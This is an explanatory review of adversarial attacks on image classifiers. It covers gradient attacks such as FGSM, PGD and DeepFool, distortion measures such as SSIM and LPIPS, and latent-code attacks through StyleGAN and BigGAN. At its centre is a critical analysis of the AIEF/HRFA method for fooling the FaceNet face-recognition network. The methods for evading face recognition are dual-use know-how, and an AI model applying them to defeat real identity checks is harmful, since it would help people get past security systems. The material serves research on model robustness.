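# Identifying effective perturbation features in adversarial attacks to reduce distortion

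## Adversarial perturbations, their visibility and what makes one efficient

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, designed to make a model give a wrong output while a person would still judge the input as before. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that use a picture's pixel values to compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest score. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described the effect in such networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried, they found a nearly identical one that the network misclassified. In a typical case shown in the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a network called VGG-19 recognised a robin with 98.23% confidence, but misclassified the same photograph after a change of at most 4 brightness levels out of 255 at any pixel.

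Such an attack usually alters nearly all of the pixels, and many of these changes may contribute little to the wrong output while still making the picture look different. Several groups have therefore tried to find the effective features of an attack and to shrink or drop the rest. A feature can be a pixel, a number inside the classifier, or a number in the code from which an image generator builds a picture. It is effective if changing it has a large effect on the model's decision relative to the distortion it causes. Distortion is the difference between the attacked image and the original by some stated measure. Pruning a perturbation means setting its least useful parts to zero.

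A distortion figure means little without the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the victim model (the model under attack) gives a wrong output. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong class and succeeds only when the model assigns the image to that class. Guo and colleagues note that high success and low visibility often conflict, because stronger perturbations succeed more often but are easier to see. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that if a classifier is right on only 80% of images, an attack that accepts whichever wrong class is easiest doesn't need to change the other 20%. Including those images in the test raises the success rate and lowers the average distortion.

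### How gradients find the change

A classifier is a differentiable function of its input, so one backward pass through the network can compute, for every pixel in a picture, how fast the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. These rates make up the gradient. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the network's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. The attacker usually follows the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Brightening a pixel raises the loss if its gradient entry is positive, and darkening it does so if the entry is negative.

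Changes too small to see can add up to a different answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, all the changes shift the score in the same direction, by a total of ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 input values (a small colour photograph), weights of average size 0.01 and steps of 1/255, the shift is about 5.9, although no value has moved by more than one brightness level. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), small adversarial perturbations are possible for a linear classifier when the score w·x is small compared with the length of the weight vector w.

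Random noise changes a network's output far less than an adversarial perturbation of the same size, because the effects of its individual pixel changes largely cancel. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues needed an average distortion of 0.058 to make a small network misclassify every image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 made the same network misclassify 5% of them.

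Goodfellow and colleagues used their argument to design an attack, the fast gradient sign method. It takes a single step, changing every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. With ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, it raised the error rate of a shallow classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%. For a linear model with two classes, this step is the most damaging change possible within the limit ε. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the pixels change, so the direction computed at the start can be wrong for a large step.

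Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient before each of them. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and α is the step length. (The "descent" in the name refers to decreasing the negative of the loss.) The attacker starts at the original picture or at a random point near it. Each step moves every pixel up or down by α. If a pixel is then more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. This repeats for a fixed number of steps or until the model makes a mistake.

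Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They also trained models on the adversarial examples that PGD produced, which makes a model robust, or resistant to such examples. Their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried.

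The PGD step does not try to minimise distortion. It uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel with almost no influence moves as far as the most influential one, and the projection limits the change without favouring a smaller one. Other attacks look for the smallest change that works. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the network as linear around the current picture, computes the shortest step to the boundary with another class, takes it, and repeats until the class changes. Its perturbations were about five times smaller on average than those of the fast gradient sign method, and about ten times smaller on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A method that removes unnecessary perturbation should therefore show a larger improvement over a signed-gradient attack than over one whose perturbations were already close to the minimum.

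### Measures of distortion

The simplest measures are computed from the changes to a picture's N values. The table shows five of these measures for two perturbations of a picture with 100 values.

| Measure | Calculation | One value changed by 0.5 | All 100 values changed by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of values that differ | 1 | 100 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.5 | 5 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of the squared changes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
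| L∞ (L-infinity) | largest absolute change | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Root mean square deviation (RMSD) | L2 divided by √N | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first perturbation is smaller under L0 and L1, the second is smaller under L∞, and the two are equal under L2 and RMSD. Pruning always lowers L0 but leaves L∞ unchanged unless it removes the largest change.

The measured size of a perturbation depends on the convention used. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once in L0 if any of its three colour values has changed, while the *Foolbox* library (2017) counts each value separately. *Foolbox* also offers a mean absolute distance, which is L1 divided by N. Szegedy and colleagues compute RMSD on pixel values between 0 and 1. In *HRFA*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) define it for a picture of n × n pixels as (1/n)‖x − x_ori‖₂, the L2 distance between the attacked picture x and the original x_ori, divided by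 n. The two formulas agree for a grey picture, but if the L2 distance covers three colour values per pixel, the *HRFA* value is √3 times larger. The pixel scale matters even more, since a distortion of 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 14.8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

All of these treat the picture as a list of unrelated numbers. The structural similarity index (SSIM), from Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, instead compares matching patches of two pictures by brightness, contrast and structure. In the simplified form that the German organisation appliedAI sets out, the score for a pair of patches is

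SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightnesses, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances, σ₁₂ the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. Averaging over patches gives the score for the whole picture, and identical pictures score 1. Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of boats in five ways, all with nearly the same mean squared error (the square of RMSD). The average SSIM ranged from 0.99 for a uniform shift in brightness to 0.69 for heavy JPEG compression.

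Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018), compares two pictures by their activations (the numbers a layer outputs) at several layers of a trained image network. At each of these layers, it scales the activations to unit length at each position, subtracts one picture's from the other's, multiplies each channel by a weight, and squares and sums the result. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers to get the distance. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to people's choices of which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. On this test, L2 and SSIM matched people's choices only about 63% of the time. Despite its name, LPIPS rises as two pictures grow less alike, so an attacker wants a low LPIPS but a high SSIM. LPIPS can itself be attacked because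 it relies on a network. appliedAI found that perturbations built against the network VGG-16 shifted the LPIPS scores computed with that same network.

### Access to the model, and which numbers to change

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. An attacker can work around this limit with a transfer attack, building the perturbation on a surrogate model they can inspect and then trying it on the victim. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, examples built on a network with two layers of 200 units fooled a network with two layers of 100 units on 20.3% of images, at an average distortion of 0.065. Examples built on a heavily regularised linear classifier fooled the same 100-unit network on 48.1%, but at an average distortion of 0.14.

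How much of a perturbation is unnecessary depends partly on the attack setting. A white-box attacker can track the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and stop as soon as it falls below zero. In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot measure the victim's margin and so has a reason to push the example well past the surrogate model's decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner used such high-confidence examples to transfer attacks from an ordinary network to one protected by defensive distillation. Part of the extra change may be unnecessary on a given victim, but the attacker cannot tell which part from the surrogate alone.

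The attacker also chooses which numbers to change, and these need not be pixel values. An image generator is a network g that turns a short list of numbers z, the latent code, into a picture g(z). Each number in the code is called a latent feature. Many generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained against a second network that distinguishes generated pictures from real ones. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, a GAN that produces faces of 1024 × 1024 pixels. Its latent code has 512 numbers, which an eight-layer network converts into a second code of the same length. This second code controls 18 successive layers, two for each resolution from 4 × 4 pixels upwards. When Karras and colleagues copied layer settings from one face to another, the coarsest layers transferred pose,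 face shape and glasses. The middle layers transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the finest layers transferred mainly the colour scheme.

An attack on the latent code adds one step to an attack on pixels. The victim model f classifies g(z), the gradient passes back through f and then through g, and the attacker adjusts z, as Ye and colleagues did. To attack an existing photograph, the attacker must first find a code that reproduces it. A single latent feature can alter thousands of pixels, so the result tends to look like a change in the object or the background rather than like noise. Latent features can also differ greatly in how much they alter the picture per unit of change, so a feature with a large influence on the classifier does not guarantee an efficient attack.

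### A worked example with four features

Suppose that a model is linear, that it classifies a picture correctly with a margin of 3.5, and that an attacker can change four features. One unit of change in the right direction lowers the margin by w = (4, 3, 1, 1); these are the sizes of the gradient entries. The features also differ in how much they show. Let δ be the change to a feature and let the distortion be the sum of c·δ² over the four features, with visibility costs c = (8, 1, 1, 4). Weighting errors by their visibility in this way is an old idea in image quality research, as Wang and colleagues recount. The attacker has to make the sum of w·δ reach 3.5 with as little distortion as possible. (Strictly, the margin must fall below zero, so real attacks add a little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply their final perturbation by 1.02.)

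A tiny increase in one δ raises the distortion at the rate 2cδ and lowers the margin at the rate w. At the optimum, the ratio 2cδ/w must be equal for all four features. If it were lower for one of them, the attacker could shift some of the work onto that feature and save distortion. The best change is therefore proportional to w/c, that is, δ = k·w/c with the same factor k throughout. The requirement that the effects add up to 3.5 fixes k at 3.5 divided by the sum of w²/c. Putting these changes into the formula for distortion gives

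least distortion = margin² / Σ(w²/c) = 12.25 / (2 + 9 + 1 + 0.25) = 12.25 / 12.25 = 1

| Feature | Effect w | Cost c | w²/c | Best change δ | Margin removed | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0.143 | 0.571 | 0.163 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0.857 | 2.571 | 0.735 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.020 |
| Sum | | | 12.25 | | 3.5 | 1 |

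When all costs equal 1, the rule reduces to the formula Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give for a linear classifier. That formula moves the input along w by a distance equal to the margin divided by the length of w.

Feature 1 has the largest gradient, but an attack on it alone needs a change of 0.875, which gives a weighted distortion of 8 × 0.875² = 6.13. Feature 2 has a smaller gradient but the largest w²/c. An attack on it alone needs a change of 1.17, which gives a weighted distortion of 1.36. An importance score estimates how much a feature contributes to the decision or to the attack. A score based only on the gradient would pick feature 1 here, although attacking feature 2 causes less weighted distortion.

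Features 3 and 4 together supply only a tenth of the best change's effect, but the attack fails without them. Setting both back to zero lowers the distortion to 0.90 and leaves an effect of 3.14, short of the 3.5 required. Enlarging the two remaining changes by 11% restores the attack, at a distortion of 1.11. The same formula holds for any subset of the features, with the sum of w²/c running only over those that remain. Each removal shrinks that sum, so pruning an attack that was already well spread always increases the distortion it needs.

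Pruning therefore lowers distortion only if the attack overshoots, if it divided its perturbation poorly among the features, or if distortion is measured by the number of altered elements. Suppose the attacker makes all four changes one seventh larger than necessary, for an effect of 4 and a distortion of 1.31. Deleting features 3 and 4 leaves an effect of 3.59, and the attack still works at a distortion of 1.17. But shrinking all four changes back to the boundary would reduce the distortion to 1, so the fair comparison for a pruned attack is the unpruned attack after shrinking. Overshoot can be much larger. The linear construction in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* moves the picture twice as far as needed to reach the boundary, which quadruples any squared distortion.

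An attack spreads its budget badly when it moves every feature equally, as a single signed-gradient step does. Each change must then be 3.5/9 = 0.389, and the distortion is 2.12. Removing features 1 and 4 and enlarging the other two changes to 0.875 cuts the distortion to 1.53, which is still about 50% higher than that of the best change. The order reverses under L0, where the best change scores 4 and the attack on feature 2 alone scores 1, even though the latter's weighted distortion is 36% higher.

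The example assumes that effects and costs add up. In a network, w changes as the picture changes and depends on what else the attack has altered, so a ranking made at the original picture can be out of date by the time the attack reaches the decision boundary. The costs c are even harder to obtain because the attacker has to take them from a measure of distortion. With plain L2 on pixels, all the costs are equal, so w²/c ranks the pixels exactly as gradient magnitude does.

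## Learned weights on the latent features of a face generator

Chen and colleagues described Attack by Identifying Effective Features (AIEF), a method for finding effective features in the latent code of a face generator, in a January 2020 preprint. AIEF gives every latent feature a weight, adjusts the weights during the attack, and treats the features with the largest weights as effective. Chen and colleagues concluded that the effective features make up less than half of the code, and that an attacker can trade attack strength against distortion by choosing how many of them to change.

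### Latent attacks on smaller pictures

Earlier attacks on latent codes mostly used small pictures. *LatentPoison* (Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta, 2017) used a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses a picture into a code and a second network rebuilds the picture from it. The faces measured 64 × 64 pixels, and each code had 200 numbers. Creswell and colleagues learned a single change, Δz, that could be added to or subtracted from almost any face's code to switch the rebuilt face between smiling and not smiling. A person would see the difference too, so this is not an adversarial perturbation in the usual sense. But they wanted to change as few latent features as possible, because they expected that changes to many features would be easier to detect.

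To change fewer features, Creswell and colleagues added a penalty on the size of Δz to the loss, using either its L1 or its L2 norm. The L1 penalty concentrated the change in fewer features. In the attack on an already trained autoencoder, a classifier's average confidence in the new label was 0.94 with L1 and 0.98 with L2 when the attack added a smile, and 0.96 with L1 and 0.95 with L2 when it removed one. They concluded that sparsity had no clear effect on the quality of the attack.

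Sparsity did make detection easier in one respect, because changing fewer features meant changing each of them more. The training of Creswell and colleagues' autoencoder pushes each latent number towards a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so 99.5% of values should lie between −2.807 and 2.807. Changing a single number by 1 takes it outside that range with a probability of 0.04, changing it by 2 with a probability of 0.2, and changing it by 5 with a probability of 0.98. Of the six attacks they compared, only two were likely to pass a test for values outside this range, and both used the L2 penalty.

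Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, generated new pictures instead of altering existing ones. They searched the latent code of a class-conditional GAN for a picture that shows the requested class but that the victim model misclassifies. The pictures were handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels), house numbers (32 × 32) and small faces. One term of the loss penalised any latent feature that moved more than ε from its random starting value, with the same ε for every feature.

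Since there was no original to compare with, Song and colleagues asked five people to label each picture and counted a success only when the majority chose the intended class. Against models trained to resist PGD, the attack succeeded on more than 84% of the pictures in each of the three datasets. In another test, people saw a real digit and an adversarial picture and had to pick the adversarial one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 76.8% of the time for the latent attack and 92.9% of the time for a PGD attack with nearly the same success rate.

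Chen and colleagues argued that latent attacks had stayed at low resolution because a large picture requires so many coupled features, and they described AIEF as the first high-resolution attack. But *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), a preprint first posted two months earlier and revised in October 2020, also attacks a gender classifier with StyleGAN faces of 1024 × 1024 pixels. Its method moves every style variable (a scale or an offset that StyleGAN computes from the latent code for one of its layers) by the same step of 0.004, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, and stops when the classifier makes a mistake, usually after 2 to 10 steps. A high-resolution attack can therefore work without learned weights, at least on a task with two classes, so the case for AIEF's weights depends on whether they lower the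 distortion.

### Why a face takes 9,216 coupled features

StyleGAN normally sends the same 512 numbers to all 18 of its layers. This is enough to generate a new face, but Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) got poor results in *Image2StyleGAN* when they tried to fit those 512 numbers to a given photograph. They got much better results by giving each layer its own 512 numbers, for a total of 18 × 512 = 9,216 latent features. A 1024 × 1024 colour image contains 3,145,728 values, or about 341 for each latent feature.

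Abdal and colleagues find the code by gradient descent. They start from the code of the average face, generate a picture, compare it with the photograph and adjust all the numbers in the code to reduce the difference. They repeat this 5,000 times, which takes just under seven minutes on one graphics processor. The error for a face levels off after about 1,000 steps. The comparison combines the squared pixel error with differences between the two images' activations in the network VGG-16. With pixel error alone, the fitted faces lost detail. Even with both terms, a fitted portrait was slightly too smooth and lacked minor details.

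AIEF also begins by encoding the photograph. Any difference between the photograph and its reconstruction counts as distortion, even before the attack changes any features.

The features are coupled because of how StyleGAN uses them. Each layer produces many maps of activations, called channels, that cover the whole picture. StyleGAN normalises each channel, then multiplies it by a scale and adds an offset, both computed from that layer's 512 numbers. The scale and offset, together called a style, are the same at every position, so a style affects the entire picture, as Karras and colleagues point out. The next layer mixes the channels, and the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others.

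Codes for different layers are not independent. Karras and colleagues tested this with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. A generator trained with mixed codes for 90% of its pictures scored 4.40 when all layers received the same code, 5.11 when the layers shared two different codes, and 9.03 with four. Without mixed codes in training, the score with four codes was 17.41. An attack that changes 18 lists of numbers separately can therefore produce combinations that the generator renders poorly.

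### Two losses and two alternating updates

AIEF generates the attacked picture as

x = dec( z + (σ/Σσ) · Δz )

Here dec is the generator, z is the code of the original face, Δz is the change to it, and σ holds one weight per feature. The multiplication is feature by feature. Dividing the weights by their sum, Σσ, makes them add up to 1, so a larger weight on one feature leaves less for the others.

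In the main experiment, the victim model is FaceNet, a face recognition network that Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) introduced. FaceNet converts a face into 128 numbers, which define a point on a sphere of radius 1. Training moves the points for photographs of the same person closer together and the points for different people further apart. The squared distance between two points ranges from 0 for identical faces to 4 for points on opposite sides of the sphere. Chen and colleagues counted two pictures as a match if this distance was under 1.242, a threshold Schroff and colleagues had chosen on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of photographs.

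AIEF uses two losses. The image loss measures how much the generated picture differs from the original photograph. The prediction loss is

max(0, 1.6 − D)

where D is the FaceNet distance between the same two pictures. The attack alternates between two updates:

- It keeps Δz fixed and changes σ to reduce the image loss, with a learning rate of 0.2.
- It keeps σ fixed and changes Δz to reduce the prediction loss, with a learning rate of 0.005.

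Both updates use Adam, a version of gradient descent that divides each number's step by the recent size of its gradient. The attack runs for 100 iterations. A distance of 1.242 is enough to prevent a match, but AIEF is designed to overshoot it, and the prediction loss reaches zero only at 1.6.

Chen and colleagues found the largest learned weights on what they called middle to superficial features, meaning those in the middle layers and the layers closer to the final image. The coarsest layers, which set pose and face shape, had smaller weights.

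### What pruning did to 1,000 faces

Chen and colleagues then restricted the attack to the features with the largest weights and averaged the results over 1,000 faces. The deviation in the table is the root mean square deviation, computed with the *HRFA* formula given earlier on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The last two columns give the difference from the row above.

| Features changed | Face distance | Deviation | Added distance | Added deviation |
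|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.923 | 8.15 | | |
| 50% | 1.295 | 9.90 | 0.372 | 1.75 |
| 70% | 1.543 | 10.36 | 0.248 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 1.620 | 12.96 | 0.077 | 2.60 |

The bottom row contains the best evidence for AIEF. The 30% of features with the smallest weights add 2.60 to the deviation but only 0.077 to the face distance. Leaving them unchanged lowers the deviation by 20% and the distance by 5%, and the average distance stays well above the threshold. But part of this result comes from the ceiling in the prediction loss. The loss stops improving once the distance reaches 1.6, which the full attack has already reached, so extra features could add little distance.

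The middle rows fit the claim less well. The group between 30% and 50% adds 0.21 of distance per unit of deviation, while the group between 50% and 70% adds 0.54. If the weights ranked features by their effect per unit of distortion, each group should be less efficient than the one before. Coupling between features could produce this pattern even with a good ranking, but the table does not show that the features with the largest weights are the most efficient.

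At 50%, the average distance is 1.295, just above the threshold of 1.242. That average is not enough to support Chen and colleagues' inference that most faces stop matching once the attack can change more than half of the features. The largest distance among the four faces they picture is 1.65. If no other face exceeded it, the average would guarantee only that at least 13% of the faces were above the threshold. The same calculation for the 70% row gives at least 74%. The table gives only averages, not the attack success rate at each level, which would show how many faces stopped matching.

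The 50% row also lacks a fair baseline. The full attack exceeds the threshold by 0.378 on average, so an attacker could reduce its distortion just by stopping earlier. Replacing the 1.6 in the prediction loss with 1.3 would show how much deviation an unpruned attack needs to reach about the same distance as the pruned one. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of the drop from 12.96 to 9.90 comes from choosing good features and how much from a weaker attack.

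A row for 0% is also missing. It would show the deviation caused by encoding alone, and the face distance too, since FaceNet may give different outputs for a photograph and its reconstruction. Unrelated deviations add as squares, so if the encoding error were 7, for example, and unrelated to the attack's own change, that change would be only about 4.2 at 30%, where the total is 8.15. Pruning can reduce only the attack's part, so the total deviation understates the relative effect of pruning.

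### Ten times the deviation of PGD

Chen and colleagues compared the full attack with PGD, which changed pixels directly over the same number of iterations and with a step length of 1. They also applied three defences to the attacked pictures. JPEG compression discards fine detail, random resizing and padding shifts the picture and adds a black border, and pixel deflection replaces some pixels with nearby ones and smooths the result.

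| Defence | AIEF distance | PGD distance | AIEF deviation | PGD deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.620 | 1.633 | 12.96 | 1.32 |
| JPEG compression | 1.617 | 0.992 | 13.20 | 2.71 |
| Random resizing and padding | 1.487 | 0.329 | 41.32 | 40.22 |
| Pixel deflection | 1.566 | 0.351 | 14.73 | 10.16 |

Without a defence, PGD achieved a slightly larger face distance than AIEF with about a tenth of the deviation. If the formula covers all three colour values of a pixel, changing every value by one brightness level would give a deviation of 1.73, so PGD's typical change was smaller than one level. Encoding cannot explain the whole gap, because even if it caused all of the 8.15 deviation measured at 30%, AIEF's own change at 100% would still be about 10.1, again assuming that the encoding error and the attack's change are unrelated. By this measure, AIEF is a high-distortion attack, though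 pruning can reduce its distortion somewhat.

Chen and colleagues argued that the larger deviation is acceptable because the changes are semantic (they alter the face or its surroundings instead of adding noise) and leave the crucial parts of the picture unaffected. Keeping those parts unaffected matters especially for face recognition because the middle layers, which have some of the largest weights, control facial features people use to recognise each other. If a change makes the face look like someone else, FaceNet's "no match" result is correct, and the picture is not an adversarial example. Song and colleagues had used human labels to rule out this kind of false success.

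The defences reversed the ranking. All three brought PGD's average distance below 1.242, while AIEF stayed above it. (The black border accounts for most of the deviation under random padding.) AIEF changes larger structures, which compression and smoothing are less likely to remove. But its deviation was also ten times larger before the defences were applied, and the experiment does not show which difference explains the result. A PGD attack with a deviation of about 13 would be the natural comparison.

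In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced StyleGAN with BigGAN, which generates 512 × 512-pixel images of ImageNet classes. Its latent code has 128 features with no hierarchy of layers. They changed the prediction loss to the probability that the victim model assigned to the correct class, and the learning rates to 0.01 for σ and 0.1 for Δz, so Δz now had the higher rate.

The attack succeeded on more than 95% of pictures for each of three classifiers, ResNet152, DenseNet121 and VGG19. ResNet152 classified a goldfinch as a quill pen and a steel arch bridge as a lacewing fly after changes to the background or the object's shape. The distortion was of the same order as for faces. The experiment covered only four classes because the public version of BigGAN that Chen and colleagues used could generate only those. They did not prune the BigGAN attack, so the experiment shows that the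 latent attack works with another generator but does not test the weights.

### What the weights respond to

AIEF's two updates make it possible to work out what a large weight means. Let sᵢ = σᵢ/Σσ be the share of feature i, and let gᵢ be the rate at which the image loss rises when feature i of the code increases. The feature's actual change is sᵢΔzᵢ. Raising σₖ increases the share of feature k and reduces every other share in proportion, so the chain rule gives

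∂(image loss)/∂σₖ = ( gₖΔzₖ − Σᵢ sᵢgᵢΔzᵢ ) / Σσ

The product gₖΔzₖ is the rate at which the image loss would rise if feature k moved further in its current direction. The sum averages this rate over all features, weighted by their shares. Gradient descent therefore raises a feature's weight if moving it further would change the picture less than average, and lowers the weight if it would change the picture more.

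FaceNet's output does not appear in the formula, so it can affect σ only through Δz, which the other update adjusts to reduce the prediction loss. The gradient of that loss with respect to Δzₖ is sₖ times FaceNet's sensitivity to feature k, but Adam weakens FaceNet's influence by dividing by the gradient's recent size. A feature with a strong effect on FaceNet therefore moves about as far per step as one with a weak effect, provided both gradients keep a steady sign. So Δz mainly carries information about direction, and only a little about how much each feature matters to FaceNet.

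The image loss gives a simpler explanation for the large weights on middle to superficial features. A change in pose or face shape moves edges across the whole picture and produces a large image loss, so the σ update will tend to give such features low weights whatever the victim model is. Running AIEF with a random Δz, or against a model with random weights, would show whether the pattern depends on FaceNet.

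The weights could still reduce distortion, since an efficient attack has to account for how visible each change is. The earlier example with four features, where the effects were w = (4, 3, 1, 1), the visibilities were c = (8, 1, 1, 4), and the minimum distortion was 1, shows how this can help or hurt. Suppose the image loss equals the weighted distortion and the σ update runs to its minimum while Δz stays fixed. The shares are then proportional to 1/(c·Δz²), so the actual changes, share times Δz, are proportional to 1/(c·Δz). The best changes are proportional to w/c.

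The table compares these fitted weights with equal weights. In each case the whole change is scaled until it removes the margin of 3.5.

| Entries of Δz | Distortion with equal weights | Distortion with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| All the same size | 2.12 | 1.29 |
| Proportional to the effect w | 2.39 | 2.97 |

Fitting the weights removes most of the unnecessary distortion when the entries of Δz have the same size. When Δz already reflects the features' effects, fitting the weights makes the attack worse, because a feature that moves further produces more image loss and so has its weight reduced. Adam's steps are nearly equal, so the first row describes AIEF more closely, and the weights may well have helped. But they would have done so by avoiding features that produce a lot of image loss, without finding the ones that influence the victim model most. With equal entries in Δz, features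 2 and 3 receive the same weight, although feature 2 has three times the effect. Feature 1, which has the largest effect, gets the smallest weight.

Chen and colleagues did not run the comparisons that could settle this for a real generator. They could have compared the learned weights with equal weights of 1/9,216, stopping both attacks at the same face distance. For the pruning experiment, they could have kept a random 50% of the features, or shuffled the learned weights within each layer, to test whether the ranking contains more than a preference for certain layers. They could also have pruned features by the size of their change. Abdal and colleagues did something similar when they transferred facial expressions between portraits. They set a channel of the difference between two codes to zero if its L2 norm was below 1, to remove unwanted changes such as those in the background.

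Ranking also cannot find effective features outside the set being ranked. AIEF's 9,216 features do not include StyleGAN's noise inputs, which are random maps that determine details such as the position of individual hairs. Poursaeed and colleagues attacked both the noise inputs and the latent code. They generally found it easier to fool the classifier through the noise, though they cautioned that different step sizes make a fair comparison difficult. The noise changes were also barely noticeable.

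### The version without weights

A later version of the same preprint dropped the learned weights, so the method no longer produces a separate number showing whether a feature is effective. Ye and colleagues renamed the method HRFA (High-Resolution Feature-based Attack), and it now adjusts the latent code to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses.

The new loss determines how much each feature changes more directly. At its minimum, the gradients of the two terms cancel for every feature, so the last small change to each feature gains the same prediction loss per unit of image loss. In the four-feature example, this makes the changes proportional to w/c, which is the best possible allocation. Each feature's update accounts for both the effect on the victim model and the distortion of the image, whereas AIEF handles them in separate steps. Some later attacks have searched the latent codes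 of diffusion models, a newer type of image generator, and others have returned to explicit selection by learning masks over pixels.

Ye and colleagues also changed how they measured success and distortion. They lowered the FaceNet threshold from 1.242 to 1.1, which Schroff and colleagues mention when discussing a figure of a few face pairs in different poses and lighting. They reported distortion as SSIM, which is higher for a closer match. HRFA scored 0.757 and PGD 0.465, whereas in the first version PGD had done far better, with a tenth of AIEF's deviation.

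The change of measure alone cannot explain the reversal. With the usual constant C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5, random noise of variance v lowers the SSIM of a featureless grey patch from 1 to about C₂/(C₂ + v). PGD's deviation of 1.32 in the first version corresponds to a variance of at most 1.7, which would leave an SSIM of about 0.97. Lowering the SSIM to 0.465 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 8 on such a patch, and more on a patch with visible texture. If PGD's perturbation behaves roughly like random noise, it was at least six times larger in the HRFA comparison than in the AIEF comparison. The reversal therefore comes at least partly from a stronger PGD setting, and is not evidence that the latent attack had become less distorting.

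## Later attacks through image generators, with and without feature selection

Most later attacks through image generators do not score individual latent features. Some select larger units instead, such as a facial attribute or a layer of the generator. When one group removed the selection step from its attack, the success rate fell by only a few percentage points.

### Choosing among five facial attributes

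*Adv-Attribute* (Jia, Yin and colleagues, 2022) describes an impersonation attack, which alters one person's photograph so that a face recognition network matches it to someone else. Like AIEF, it works through StyleGAN, but it moves the latent code only along directions for five attributes: smiling, eyeglasses, moustache, blurriness and pale skin. For each attribute i, a small network produces a list of noise values nᵢ, which the attack adds to the attribute's direction zᵢ. StyleGAN then generates the face from the code

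m + Σ(zᵢ + nᵢ)

where m is the code of the original face. The adversarial loss, L, falls as the recognition network's outputs for the attacked face and for the target person become more alike. A second loss keeps each zᵢ + nᵢ short and close in direction to zᵢ.

At each step, Jia and colleagues compute an importance score for every attribute:

gain(i) = L(without attribute i) − L(with attribute i)

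The other four attributes are present in both terms. The attack then updates only the noise network of the attribute with the largest gain. The score therefore sets the order of updates without removing any attribute. It is calculated from the adversarial loss alone, so it does not measure how visible the changes are.

Across three victim models and two face datasets, removing feature selection lowered the attack success rate by 0.6 to 3.8 percentage points, or about 2 on average. Each rate comes from 1,000 pairs of faces. If the pairs were independent, a rate near 45% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Even without selection, the attack beat the strongest earlier method in the comparison by 7 to 23 points. Jia and colleagues measured image quality only for the complete attack, so it is unknown whether selection reduced distortion.

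*Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) describes a similar attack that changes the most significant attributes first, and reports that this choice was vital to the attack's success. In the *Adv-Attribute* results, selection mattered much less, at least with only five attributes to choose from.

### Choosing a layer of the decoder

A generator's layers offer another choice. Čermák and Adam (2022), in *Adversarial Examples by Perturbing High-level Features in Intermediate Decoder Layers*, split the decoder into a first part D₁ and a second part D₂, and insert the perturbation p between them:

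x = D₂( D₁(z) + p )

The attack perturbs the latent code if the split is before the first layer, and pixels if it is after the last. Čermák and Adam chose the layer by looking at the results. In one example with photographs of animals, perturbing the first intermediate layer turned a bird entirely black against a uniform background, while perturbing the third produced almost pixel noise. They chose the second, where perturbations changed features such as beak length or fur texture.

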